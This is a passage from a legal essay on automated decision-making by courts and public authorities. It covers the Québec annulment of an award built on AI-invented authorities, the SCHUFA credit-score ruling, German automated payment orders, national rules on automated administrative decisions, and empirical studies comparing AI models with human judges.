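The court started from the principle that people who select an arbitrator may expect that person to make the decision, as Sookman (2026) explains. This follows from the maxim "he who decides must hear", which is part of the right to be heard. Presenting a case to one person is no use if someone or something else decides it. The court inferred from the invented authorities that the arbitrator had used an AI tool without supervising it. *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (Ziegler and Cyr, 2026) describes this as, in effect, handing the drafting of his reasons to a third party. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk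 Giroux, 2026) quotes the court's finding that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power".

The court did not ban AI from arbitration. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* notes that the issue was not whether using AI is in itself a ground for annulment. The law firm BLG (2026) reads the ruling as allowing AI to assist a decision-maker but never to replace one, and expects the standard to extend to judges. Arbitrators could presumably still use a program for research, or even for a first draft as in the AI Arbitrator, as long as they check the work and reach the conclusion themselves.

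It will often be hard to tell whether an arbitrator has delegated the decision to a machine. The false citations were both a defect in the award and the evidence that the arbitrator had not checked it. If the tool had cited three real and relevant cases, he could have read just as little and the clinic might never have found out. The rule forbids delegation however good the machine's work is, but a losing party will mostly discover the delegation when the work is bad. As the tools make fewer crude mistakes, courts will need other evidence, such as drafts and records of changes.

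The Quebec court's approach to output that nobody had properly considered was more workable than the one in *Pintarich*. The court let the award stand until the clinic challenged it and a judge set it aside, rather than declaring that there had never been an award, so everyone knew its status in the meantime. Ben would also be better off under that approach. If he treated a payment order as having no legal effect and was wrong, he would have missed his 30 days.

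The Quebec reasoning only partly helps him. He did not choose his judge, so he cannot complain that a person he picked has delegated the job, but he can still rely on the right to be heard. If he opposes Anna's claim and tells a judge what was wrong with the table, a judgment that a program wrote and the judge never considered would violate the maxim. The right to be heard does not help him if he stays silent, because he has given the judge no argument to consider.

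### A credit score that was already the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced almost the reverse of the *Pintarich* problem. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt and sends the score to lenders. A bank employee then decides whether to grant the loan. SCHUFA could therefore say it had decided nothing, and the bank could say a human had decided.

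Michalsons reports that the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had to examine whether a German exemption allowed the practice.

Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two arguments in the judgment. The first is that the score settled the matter in practice, since the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The second is that there would be a gap in legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. Someone subject to an automated decision has a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it, but the applicant could not then demand this information from SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not have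 it, according to the law firm Matheson.

The Verfassungsblog commentator had some reason to doubt that a score can be a decision, since a probability doesn't grant or refuse anything. Under the court's test, the same score could be a decision when it goes to a bank that follows it automatically, but only information when it goes to a bank that weighs it against other evidence. Whether SCHUFA is a decision-maker would then depend on how its customers use the score, which it may not know in detail.

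The gap in protection is the better argument, because it explains why the CJEU could find a decision without looking for a mental process. Article 22 restricts automated decisions, so a broad definition protects more people. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, the question was whether an official had exercised a power and bound the state. An output can consistently be called a decision when the person affected needs an explanation, even if it does not validly exercise a public power. Lawyers should be careful about using a definition made for one of these purposes for the other.

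In a payment order case, a program might assess whether Anna's claim "appears to be founded". If a clerk followed such assessments in nearly every case, the program's assessment would arguably be the decision under the CJEU's reasoning.

### Whether attribution is enough

Courts arguably should stop looking for a mind behind the output, because the law has long separated the person named as decision-maker from the person who does the thinking. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company objected to the wartime requisition of its factory because an official, not the minister, had considered the matter. The English Court of Appeal upheld the requisition. Ministers have too many functions to attend to each personally, so an official's decision counts in law as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. Under this *Carltona* principle, the official acts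 as the minister, not as a separate person given the minister's power, so strictly speaking it is not an exception to the rule against delegation. Celantano, too, was authorised under Australian law to act in the Deputy Commissioner's name, and nobody expected the Deputy Commissioner to study Pintarich's file.

The European Law Institute, an independent organisation of lawyers, applies a similar idea to machines. The guiding principles that Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell prepared for it attribute an automated decision to the system's operator. Under them, a company that uses a program to cancel contracts cannot tell its customers that the decision was the algorithm's and not its own. The argument is that if the law can attribute an official's decision to a minister, it can attribute a program's decision to its operator.

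The obvious objection to the comparison with *Carltona* is that a person did consider whether to requisition the factory, even though the decision was made in someone else's name. A deeming provision goes much further, because it can attribute a decision that nobody considered. An official can also notice that a case is odd and take it to a superior, while a program does so only if someone has designed it to.

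Defenders of attribution can reply that the *Carltona* principle rests on the minister's responsibility, and that an agency head may control a program more closely than he or she could control thousands of officials. This is a good reply for rule-based programs. If the head approves a rule that every payment more than 30 days late incurs a fixed charge, a human has considered that type of case, though not the individual one. The reply is less convincing for a learning system, because nobody approved the rule it applies. The operator can choose the training data and test the results, but that is more like supervising a decision-maker than making the decision.

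The difference between an operator to whom the law attributes a decision and the decision's author matters most when someone asks for reasons. The operator can pay compensation, defend a court case and repair the system. An author can also explain why the decision went against a particular person. In the SCHUFA case, if the bank had been named as decision-maker, the applicant would have had someone to blame, but the bank could not have explained the score. Having someone to blame may be enough when a late fee is miscalculated, because a recalculation settles the dispute. It is a poor substitute for an author when a person is refused a loan or a disability payment and cannot work out what to contest.

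People can also attribute a machine's output to someone who had no power over it. Since November 2025, an Australian tool has automatically classified older people for aged care funding, using data collected by human assessors. iTnews reports that the assessors could not override the tool, and that it assigned lower levels of support to some people whose health had deteriorated. Holding the assessors responsible would have been unfair and useless. The department was the right body to answer for the classifications because it could change the tool, although nobody there had considered the individual applicants.

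Attribution may be enough for people who only need to rely on a decision. Pintarich's bank did not care who had thought about the interest as long as the tax office stood by its letter. When Ben's bank receives the attachment, it likewise needs to know that the court stands behind the order before it pays Anna. Ben needs the court to answer for the order too, but he may also want to know why it accepted Anna's claim. There is little to explain here, since the order rested on her form alone. If a learning system had judged her claim well founded, the court could take responsibility for that judgment without being able to tell him how the system had reached it.

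## Fixed rules and discretion: where the law already allows decisions without a human

States have bound people without a human decision for decades. German courts have used machines to issue payment orders since 1 October 1982, when the local court in Stuttgart introduced the automated procedure in its present form. That court alone has since handled about 30 million cases this way, according to Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024), a report on the procedure's online portal. More than 20 million of them ended in an enforcement order, which lets a creditor seek payment from the debtor's wages and bank accounts. Tax offices and benefit agencies in several countries also send decisions that no official has looked at.

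Lawyers most often justify this by pointing out that some decisions leave nothing to decide. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision needs a human because someone has to choose between the outcomes that the law allows.
2. Some rules allow only one outcome once the facts are known.
3. A program that applies such a rule correctly reaches the outcome that a human would have had to reach.
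4. The person affected therefore loses nothing if no human decides.

Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023), who built a program that reasons with legal rules, give an example that fits the argument well. Spanish universities recognise a lecturer's teaching in five-year periods, which only requires counting five years of active service. An official who dislikes the lecturer must still recognise the period. But they present this as an exception. Most procedures need some interpretation even where the authority has no choice of outcome, and much of the relevant evidence does not follow directly from the available facts. The second premise therefore depends heavily on the words "once the facts are known".

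### The German order for payment, step by step

Anna used the European procedure against Ben, but she could have chosen the German one. Claimants who live abroad apply to the Wedding local court in Berlin, according to *Die maschinelle Bearbeitung der gerichtlichen Mahnverfahren* (2021), a guide by the justice administrations of the German states. Since Ben lives in Cologne, a machine would have processed her claim.

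Anna enters both addresses, the type of claim, the date of her invoice and the 900 euros. She also declares that she has already delivered whatever she owed in return, or that she owed nothing. She sends no proof. The guide tells applicants not to attach invoices or reminders, because the court would have to return them unexamined.

The online form runs a plausibility check while the applicant fills it in. Paper forms go to data entry or a scanner without anyone inspecting them first. If an entry is missing or inconsistent, the court sends the applicant a query. Otherwise, according to IWW, the procedure is completely automated. The program calculates the court fees and issues the order, which carries the court's seal and needs no signature.

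Like the European order, it must include a notice to Ben that the court has not checked the claim. He has two weeks to object and does not have to give reasons. Even a late objection counts if the court has not yet issued the enforcement order. Once he objects, either party can have the case transferred to a trial court.

If Ben stays silent, Anna applies again, stating whether he has paid anything in the meantime, and the court issues the enforcement order. In Stuttgart, this happens on average 42 days after the first application. Ben then has another two weeks to object, and an objection automatically sends the case to the trial court. Otherwise the order becomes final, according to the official service description on the FIM-Portal. Anna can start enforcement during those two weeks. The German welfare organisation Caritas warns debtors that the claim then stays enforceable for 30 years,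 and that each attempt to enforce it restarts the period.

No one has checked whether Ben ordered a table, whether Anna delivered it, whether they agreed on 900 euros, or whether he has already paid. Until 1977, a court officer at least checked whether the claimant's own account, if true, would support the claim. The German parliament abolished that check partly so that machines could process the cases. The program that arrived in Stuttgart five years later replaced very little human judgment because parliament had already removed most of it.

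People still do some of the work. In 2023, applicants in Baden-Württemberg filed about 334,000 claims electronically or by barcode and only 3,000 on paper forms. The statistical office assumed that court staff type in half of the paper forms by hand, at seven minutes each. Court officers also handle applications that the program cannot process and every order that must be delivered abroad. If Ben lived in Vienna and Anna in Cologne, a person would process the same claim, but only because delivery abroad follows different rules. A court officer also orders the attachment of a bank account, which a second program does in Anna's example. That officer checks that the enforcement order exists and has reached the debtor, but does not ask about the table. A judge considers the debt itself only if Ben objects.

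Two thirds of the Stuttgart cases ended in an enforcement order. Most of these debts were probably real, since people who owe money often have no grounds to dispute the claim. But nobody checks the claims against the facts, so the figures cannot show how many of the orders were for invented debts.

### Estonia's robot judge

Estonia's "robot judge", the best-known example of a machine that decides small claims, does not exist. In March 2019, *Wired* reported that the country's justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, its chief data officer, to design a robot judge. Others repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* also reported that the system would decide claims of under 7,000 euros and that the parties could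 appeal to a human judge.

The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the Wired article misleading and said there had never been such a project, "or even an ambition", in the Estonian public sector. The ministry did plan to automate the national order for payment procedure, which made up about half of all civil cases. At the time, court officials ran the procedure with a system that generated and sent the documents. Such automation is closer to the German procedure of 1982 than to a judge. More recently, ERR News' *Estonian court fines plaintiffs over false AI-generated claims* reported that Kaupo Kruusvee, chair of Tallinn Administrative Court, said Estonian courts do not use AI to draft decisions.

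Lenders used Estonia's payment order procedure to collect consumer loans, with a limit of 8,000 euros per claim. Estonian law requires courts to check whether a lender followed the principles of responsible lending, for instance by not lending to people who could not afford to repay. Courts cannot make that check in the payment order procedure, because nobody submits evidence. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that the courts therefore agreed to stop processing such claims for the time being. Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court, said that otherwise they were "just creating more debtors".

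Officials were already handling these cases but had no evidence to look at, so replacing a program with an official would not have solved this problem. The remedy was to move the loans into ordinary proceedings. Estonian courts received 37,538 civil cases in 2025, 7% more than the year before, and the country's supreme court attributed a considerable part of the increase to this change (Riigikohus, 2026).

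Germany instead uses a numerical limit. A lender cannot use the payment order procedure for a consumer loan if the effective annual interest rate is more than twelve percentage points above the official base rate. The lender states the rate on the application form, so a program can apply the limit. The limit keeps out the most expensive loans without any judgment about the individual borrower, but it lets through a moderately priced loan to someone who obviously could not repay it.

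### Four legal tests for public authorities

Courts issue payment orders, while tax offices, benefit agencies and other authorities follow administrative law. Four European countries set different limits on which decisions these authorities may make without a human. Their laws also provide the national authorisation that Article 22 of the GDPR requires for many fully automated decisions.

| | Allows | Excludes | Requires afterwards |
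|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act | Fully automated decisions that another legal provision permits | Decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment | Nothing special; the usual objection or court action |
| Sweden, Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 | Automated decisions in general, without a special statute | No type of decision | Correction of clear errors; the usual appeal to a court |
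| Finland, rules of 2023 | Cases that need no individual consideration, or in which an official has already provided it | Self-learning systems; automated handling of complaints | Notice of the automation; as a rule, free review by a human |
| France, decision 2018-765 DC | Decisions by an algorithm whose rules the authority has set in advance | Sensitive data; systems that revise their own rules unchecked; algorithms that must stay secret | Notice, an explanation on request, and a human decision on any complaint |

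Germany's section 35a comes closest to the argument that decisions can be automated when they involve no discretion. It has been in force since 1 January 2017, according to Ludwigs and Velling. A "margin of assessment" is an area where courts largely accept an authority's own evaluation, such as the grade for an examination answer. Most German states have copied the provision into their own law (Guckelberger, *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, 2024). The federal parliament is amending the Act, but the changes listed in *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) do not affect section 35a.

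German tax and social security law uses a different test, which depends on the individual case as well as the type of rule. Guckelberger explains that an authority may fully automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. A program can therefore decide one taxpayer's case while an official decides another's under the same rule, because only the second taxpayer reported something unusual. The authority also has considerable freedom, since it programs the filter that picks out the unusual cases.

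As Arias and colleagues describe Spanish law, a judge can check whether the authority got the facts right, followed the procedure and treated people equally. But if the law allowed several outcomes, the judge cannot ask why the authority chose one over another. If a program makes that choice, a human might never consider it, either before or after the decision, which is a good reason not to automate discretion. Most Spanish scholars reject full automation of discretionary powers, at least for now. Arias and colleagues accordingly designed their own program to check the fixed requirements and then present the remaining options to the responsible body.

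Sweden has no such limit. Its Act lists automation as one way of making a decision, next to a decision by one official or by several together. Sweden relies on the general duties of every authority, such as investigating a case properly and giving reasons, to keep automation within bounds. This is attractive for legislators because they do not have to define discretion. But someone who thinks a program should never have decided the case has no clear prohibition to cite and must argue that the decision itself was badly made.

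Finland passed legislation on automated decisions after its deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax administration in 2019 for automating decisions without a proper legal basis. Under the new rules, an authority must assess in advance which cases need individual consideration, and the program may follow only rules that people have written, which excludes learning systems, however accurate they are.

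The French Constitutional Council set a similar but narrower limit on 12 June 2018, after senators challenged a new data protection law. It accepted decisions based solely on an algorithm, subject to the conditions in the table. The authority must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. An algorithm therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision if it can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. This wording may allow a system that learned from old cases if the authority tested, approved and froze it before use. The authority would still find it hard to explain how the system worked if its rules consisted of millions of numerical weights.

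Unlike Germany, France does not generally exclude discretionary decisions from full automation. An authority may turn its discretion into published criteria and let a program apply them, as long as an official handles any complaint. In Austria, a draft on the Parliament's website would allow fully automated written decisions in general administrative procedure and even for administrative penalties. According to the papers for the later government bill, also from the Parliament, nobody can assess the data protection risks until it is clear which matters will be automated. A general law can permit automation, but whether anything is lost by automating discretion also depends on the rules and facts of each field.

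### Clear rules and uncertain facts

Suppose a camera photographs Ben's car at 68 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50, while his partner is driving. A fixed table sets the fine, so nobody has a choice about the amount. But in Germany only the driver is liable for speeding, and the number plate doesn't identify the driver, so someone has to find out who it was.

For most minor traffic offences, Dutch law makes the registered keeper of the car liable for the fine, whoever was driving, with exceptions such as theft. A program therefore needs only the number plate and the register to identify whom to fine. In *Falk v. the Netherlands* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights accepted such a fine for a man who said someone else had been driving when his car failed to stop for a pedestrian. He had been able to challenge the fine in court.

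The Dutch legislature thus made the decision suitable for automation by changing what it depends on. Ben would owe nothing under the German rule and the full fine under the Dutch one. The payment order works in much the same way, because the court checks only whether Anna filled in the form properly and Ben failed to object, not whether he owes her money. In both procedures, the program takes no choice away from an official. Ben may have lost a rule under which his actual conduct mattered, but that happened when the legislature passed the law.

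Even when a rule is clear, a decision can also be wrong because the data are wrong. If an employer reports Ben's salary as 54,000 euros instead of 45,000, a tax program will calculate the correct tax on the wrong income. An official who relied on the same report would make the same mistake, unless they noticed an odd jump from last year's salary. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, wrong assumptions about income caused serious damage.

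German law is meant to let such facts be considered. Ludwigs and Velling note that an authority's duty to investigate also applies to automated procedures, and the authority must consider relevant information from the person concerned even if the program would not have checked for it. In an electronic tax return, an entry in a special free-text field sends the case to an official. This is a sensible design, but it helps only people who notice the error or know that their case is unusual, so Ben can't use the field to correct a figure he has not checked.

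### The word "reasonable"

German basic income support covers a claimant's rent as far as it is "reasonable". Suppose a city uses a ceiling of 500 euros for a single person. A program can compare each rent with the ceiling, and for most claimants that will be good enough. But if a claimant uses a wheelchair and the cheapest flat with a lift and wide doors costs 640 euros, the program cannot determine from the table of ceilings whether that rent is reasonable for her.

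German lawyers do not call this discretion, though many people would. Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, whereas "reasonable" is a vague condition with, in principle, one right answer, which a court can check in full. The wording of section 35a would therefore not rule out fully automating the decision. The test in social security law works better here, because the wheelchair is a reason for an official to handle the case, provided that the program has that information. The Finnish test also fits, because it depends directly on whether a case needs individual consideration.

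Arias and colleagues found the same difficulty in Spanish law. A city council has no discretion over planning licences and must grant one if the project meets all the requirements, but working out whether it does can take complex legal interpretation. In Madrid's school admissions, places depend partly on which district a family lives or works in, except in cases of force majeure, meaning events that nobody could foresee or avoid. The rules do not list these events, and a programmer could not list them in advance either.

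A legislature can replace "reasonable" with a figure, as Germany did for the interest rate on consumer loans. That makes the rule more predictable and easier to automate, but the figure will be wrong for some people whom "reasonable" would have protected. A parliament should therefore make this change to the law, rather than leaving it to programmers as a technical adjustment.

### Discretion that someone exercised in advance

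In the 1960s, a British ministry had discretion to give grants for industrial equipment, and it decided to refuse them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each and received no grant for them. A program could have applied the ministry's limit without error. Applying it required no discretion, because someone at the ministry had already made the choice for every applicant.

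The House of Lords upheld the policy in 1970. An authority with discretion may adopt a general rule if it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, and the ministry had listened to British Oxygen. A program that rejected every item under £25 and offered no way to argue for an exception would not meet that condition. Writing a threshold into software therefore doesn't turn a discretionary decision into a rule-bound one in law.

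In other cases, the legislature wants the criteria to be set in advance. Schools in Madrid may award a few points for "other circumstances" that they choose themselves. If a school announces beforehand that children of former pupils will get these points, a program can add them, and families are better off than if the school decided anew for each child. Whether criteria set in advance are enough depends largely on why the legislature granted the discretion. If it wanted a local body to set a standard, that body can do so once and let a program apply it, but a preset standard is not enough if the legislature wanted someone to consider each person's circumstances.

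It also matters who set the standard. A program has to handle a missing date or an address that lies in two districts, and the statute may not specify how. If a private contractor's employee settles such points while writing the code, that person makes a choice that belongs to the authority, and the authority may never learn of it. The French requirement that the authority define the rules and criteria in advance addresses this well because it obliges an official to make these choices openly.

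### How far the line holds

The distinction between fixed rules and discretion helps identify decisions that should not be fully automated. If the law gives an official a real choice about an individual, a program should not make that choice alone, especially if a judge could not reconsider it later. But allowing full automation wherever the law leaves no such choice would permit too much. Oriol Mir, in Hofmann and Pflücke's *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (2024), treats discretion as only one of four relevant distinctions, alongside the stage of the procedure, the type of algorithm, and whether the decision favours the person.

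Nothing is lost by deciding without a human only if the facts are also reliable, the wording requires no judgment about the individual, and the authority itself has openly set any thresholds. The lecturer's five years of service meet these conditions if the employment records are right, but the wheelchair user's rent does not. The payment order meets them if one accepts that it decides only whether Ben objected in time, but then it must be reliably established that he received the letter and was able to respond. The court knows only when the order was delivered to his address.

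## Accuracy, equal treatment and cost: the case for leaving humans out

Suppose that Ben does object to Anna's claim. He says the table wobbles and he should get 300 euros off. Anna says his floor is uneven. Somebody now has to weigh photographs, messages and a joiner's letter, and decide whether the table was as good as a buyer could reasonably expect. Anyone who would automate only decisions that need no judgment must send this case to a human. The most ambitious argument for full automation would not:

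1. People bound by a decision have a claim to a correct one, made in good time and consistent with decisions in similar cases.
2. A machine can supply such decisions better than a human can.
3. Adding a human makes the result worse or slower.
4. Requiring a human therefore wrongs the people it is meant to protect.

Unlike the argument from consent, the argument from accuracy covers people who never agreed to anything. If a program is more likely than a judge to decide Ben's case correctly, not having chosen the program gives him little reason to want the judge. The law professor Aziz Huq gives roughly this reply to people who claim a right to a human decision.

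### Volokh's test for an AI judge

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, proposed assessing an AI judge only by its output. He named his test after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges write opinions in the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. Because most litigants don't get the best judge, the program doesn't have to match the best judge and passes if it does at least as well as the average one.

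The panel judges opinions by how persuasive it finds them. Volokh preferred this test to correctness because experts disagree about what is correct, and a single expert may find several answers defensible. His AI judge would use the same test. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, estimate how persuasive each one was, and adopt the result whose opinion scored highest. In Ben's case, it would draft opinions awarding him nothing, 300 euros and several amounts in between.

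Courts would adopt AI judges in stages. At first the program only drafts opinions for a judge to review. If judges almost never change the drafts and the program passes the test, the court promotes it to deciding cases, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. One thorough evaluation then replaces the review of each opinion. Volokh wanted businesses to try AI judges in arbitration first, and he thought most American courts would need constitutional authorisation to use them. For questions of fact he proposed a different test, in which the contestants assess recorded testimony and the organisers know the truth from evidence they have held back.

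No program could have taken the test in 2019, but *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) came close to running it. Sixteen American contracts professors answered the kind of questions students ask in office hours. They then compared anonymous pairs of answers, one by a colleague and one by a Google model, and chose the one they preferred. In 2,918 comparisons they preferred the model's answer about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, against 12% of their colleagues' answers. The models did about as well on policy questions and hypothetical cases as on recall. Longer answers tended to win, but differences in style explained only part of the gap. A tutoring answer doesn't decide a case or make anyone lose money. Still, the result, obtained with models from 2025, makes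 it hard to argue that AI can't meet a professional standard of legal analysis.

### Models and judges on the same cases

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges had given some weight to sympathy, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

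In a later experiment by the same two researchers, the court had to choose which jurisdiction's law applied after a passenger was hurt in a traffic accident while getting a lift from a friend. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 chose correctly every time, while the 61 federal judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

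In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Katz and Zamir compared three models with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas people balanced the two. The models' answers also varied far less than people's.

These results clearly favour the machine only where the law has one answer. A judge who applies the wrong jurisdiction's law to the accident has made a mistake, and the passenger would have been better off with GPT-5. But a judge who is a little more lenient with a sympathetic defendant may be showing either a human failing or the wisdom people want from judges. Katz and Zamir's finding needn't count against the models, since they followed their instructions. It does mean that someone has to specify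 how much weight a program gives justice when it conflicts with a rule, a choice that human judges currently make without stating it.

Bail decisions allow a different kind of comparison, because a released defendant either turns up in court or doesn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI and judicial bail decisions in *Man and Machine*. The best-known study, by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. In simulations, their algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

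Other results in the review favor humans. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that a simple scoring tool used in American courts misclassified more defendants than the judges did and recommended cash bail too often. In all such comparisons, researchers have to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, because nobody can observe it. Most of the tools in use are also old statistical formulas with a handful of inputs, so their mixed record is weak evidence of what a current system could do with the whole case file.

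Human checking often achieves little, but some people do improve on a machine's decisions. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the tool's score followed it 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they used relevant details that it did not have. However, a defendant can't choose one of these better judges, and a law that requires only "a human" doesn't guarantee one.

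### How far the outcome depends on the judge

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. It tested whether each magistrate's decisions could be reproduced by a small decision tree, a chain of at most five yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and pending charges. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree reproduced at least 85% of the decisions.

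That figure leaves out about 18% of all cases, which the researchers excluded because no good simple model could explain them. For a magistrate with the average share of such cases, 85% of the rest is about 70% of the total. The researchers read the records of 100 excluded cases and found clerical errors, charges in other counties, and details that the database did not record, such as how violent an assault had been. So magistrates do respond to the individual case, but mostly in a minority of hearings. Manchanda and colleagues do not want to replace judges, partly because people need someone to turn to when the data about them are wrong.

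Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite similar findings from other fields. In one bail experiment, a two-factor rule best described the decisions of three quarters of the participants. American federal courts apply tests with up to thirteen factors to decide whether consumers would confuse two trademarks, but only two of the factors seem to affect the result. The more famous finding that parole decisions get harsher as a session goes on and milder after a meal break is less secure. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) notes that critics have attributed much of the pattern to the order of the cases.

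The Texas study's consistency figures reflect worse on human judges than its decision trees do. In similar cases, magistrates matched their own earlier decisions 76% of the time. Two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random between the two possible outcomes. The models of two of the magistrates gave opposite answers for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. A young defendant's liberty can therefore depend on which magistrate hears the case. Clearer guidelines might narrow the gap, but these magistrates already worked under the same rules. A single program would apply the same approach to everyone.

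### Tests that nobody can run on human judges

Testers can't expect an honest result if they hand a judge two copies of a case file that differ only in the defendant's race. They can run this test on a program thousands of times if they clear its memory in between. Volokh regarded the removal of human prejudice as the main advantage of an AI judge over a human judge with AI help. A program can also pick up prejudices, for instance from past judgments, but a court can test for them before it lets the program decide any cases.

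Testers can vary many things besides race. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) observe that a good judge must be open to argument but must not simply side with the better advocate. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had split. They had stronger and weaker AI advocates argue each side before a range of models, and measured how much the quality of the advocate changed the outcome. A court could use such a test, which human judges have never had to pass, to reject a program that a clever lawyer can sway too easily.

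Testing a central system also costs less per decision. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) points out that agencies can often reuse one evaluation across many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of cases. He proposes that agencies keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and that they follow a new procedure when a change to the system amounts to a change in the rule. He also proposes that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their systems. Agencies could not realistically audit several thousand officials in this way.

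In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a further benefit: people could consult a state-run "Judge.AI" before they act. Someone could describe a table and learn in advance whether it would count as defective. This would greatly help people who can't afford a lawyer. It would also let a large company submit ten thousand versions of a contract clause until it found one that just passed. Volokh considered hacking and the exploitation of unexpected glitches the most serious practical problems with AI judges. Even an excellent program has to draw lines somewhere, and unlimited free questions would help people find those lines, so the court would have to limit or monitor the questions.

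### When the law allows several answers

The premise that people deserve a correct decision is easiest to apply to facts, such as whether Anna delivered the table. It also works where a rule points to one result, as in the traffic accident. But one competent judge could give Ben 100 euros off and another 200, without either making a mistake. In such cases nobody can show that the machine is more accurate, because there is no agreed answer to compare its decision with.

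Volokh gets around this by using persuasion as the test. Salinas and colleagues give this approach some support, since the professors agreed with one another more than their shared preference for the AI answers would explain, most of all on policy questions. Lawyers seem to share a standard of good analysis even when there is no single right answer. But good analysis may not indicate a sound result. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports on models that predicted the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases and gave reasons. Across 60 answers scored by human readers, there was almost no correlation between how comprehensive the reasoning was and whether the prediction was right (r = 0.08). Comprehensive reasoning differs from persuasive reasoning, but a panel that reads only opinions could easily mistake either for a sound result.

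This problem grows as AI improves. A program that writes brilliantly can produce equally convincing opinions for Ben and for Anna. If the panel sees only one, it will agree with it, and the program will pass the test whichever side it chooses. Volokh answered that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled persuaders, and that if they are convinced, no further test is needed. It would be better to have the panel read the best opinion for each side, along with the case file, because an opinion can leave out an awkward fact.

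Even then some cases will stay evenly balanced. Posner, whose own experiments favour the machine on accuracy, still said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." He and Volokh can't settle this disagreement on accuracy, since either result is assumed to be acceptable, so anyone who wants a human to decide such cases needs a different reason. Consistency, speed and cost still favour the program.

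### One shared error against many scattered ones

Suppose a country's courts decide 100,000 small claims a year. Human judges get 8,000 of them wrong, for various reasons. A program gets 5,000 wrong, all because it gives too little weight to handwritten receipts, the only evidence some tenants have that they paid their rent in cash. The program makes 3,000 fewer mistakes, but these tenants now lose every time, whereas before, some judges would have believed them.

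Defenders of automation can reply that a shared error is easier to correct. Once someone notices the problem with the receipts, the court can search its records, reopen all 5,000 cases and fix the program overnight. Nobody could list the 8,000 scattered errors. The reply is strong if someone does notice the problem and the law allows the court to reopen final decisions.

Both conditions are harder to meet than they look. When human judges disagree about handwritten receipts, their conflicting judgments show lawyers and higher courts that the question is unsettled. A program that always rules the same way gives no such signal. The people it rules against may also be poor, badly informed and unlikely to appeal.

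A shared error can also survive an appeal. If a program errs in 5% of cases and an independent reviewer overlooks one error in ten, 0.5% of cases stay wrong, assuming everyone appeals. If the reviewer is a second program with the same blind spot, nearly the whole 5% may stay wrong. Buying the second program from another company may not help much. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how late a builder may finish or how long a police traffic stop may last, to 26 models from six companies and to 500 people. About half of the people gave ideal rather than reasonable amounts. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but were more alike than people's. In the human rights study, three AI evaluators agreed with one another far more than three human readers did, and their agreement reflected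 a pattern common to the models, not the humans' assessments. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two people who reason differently.

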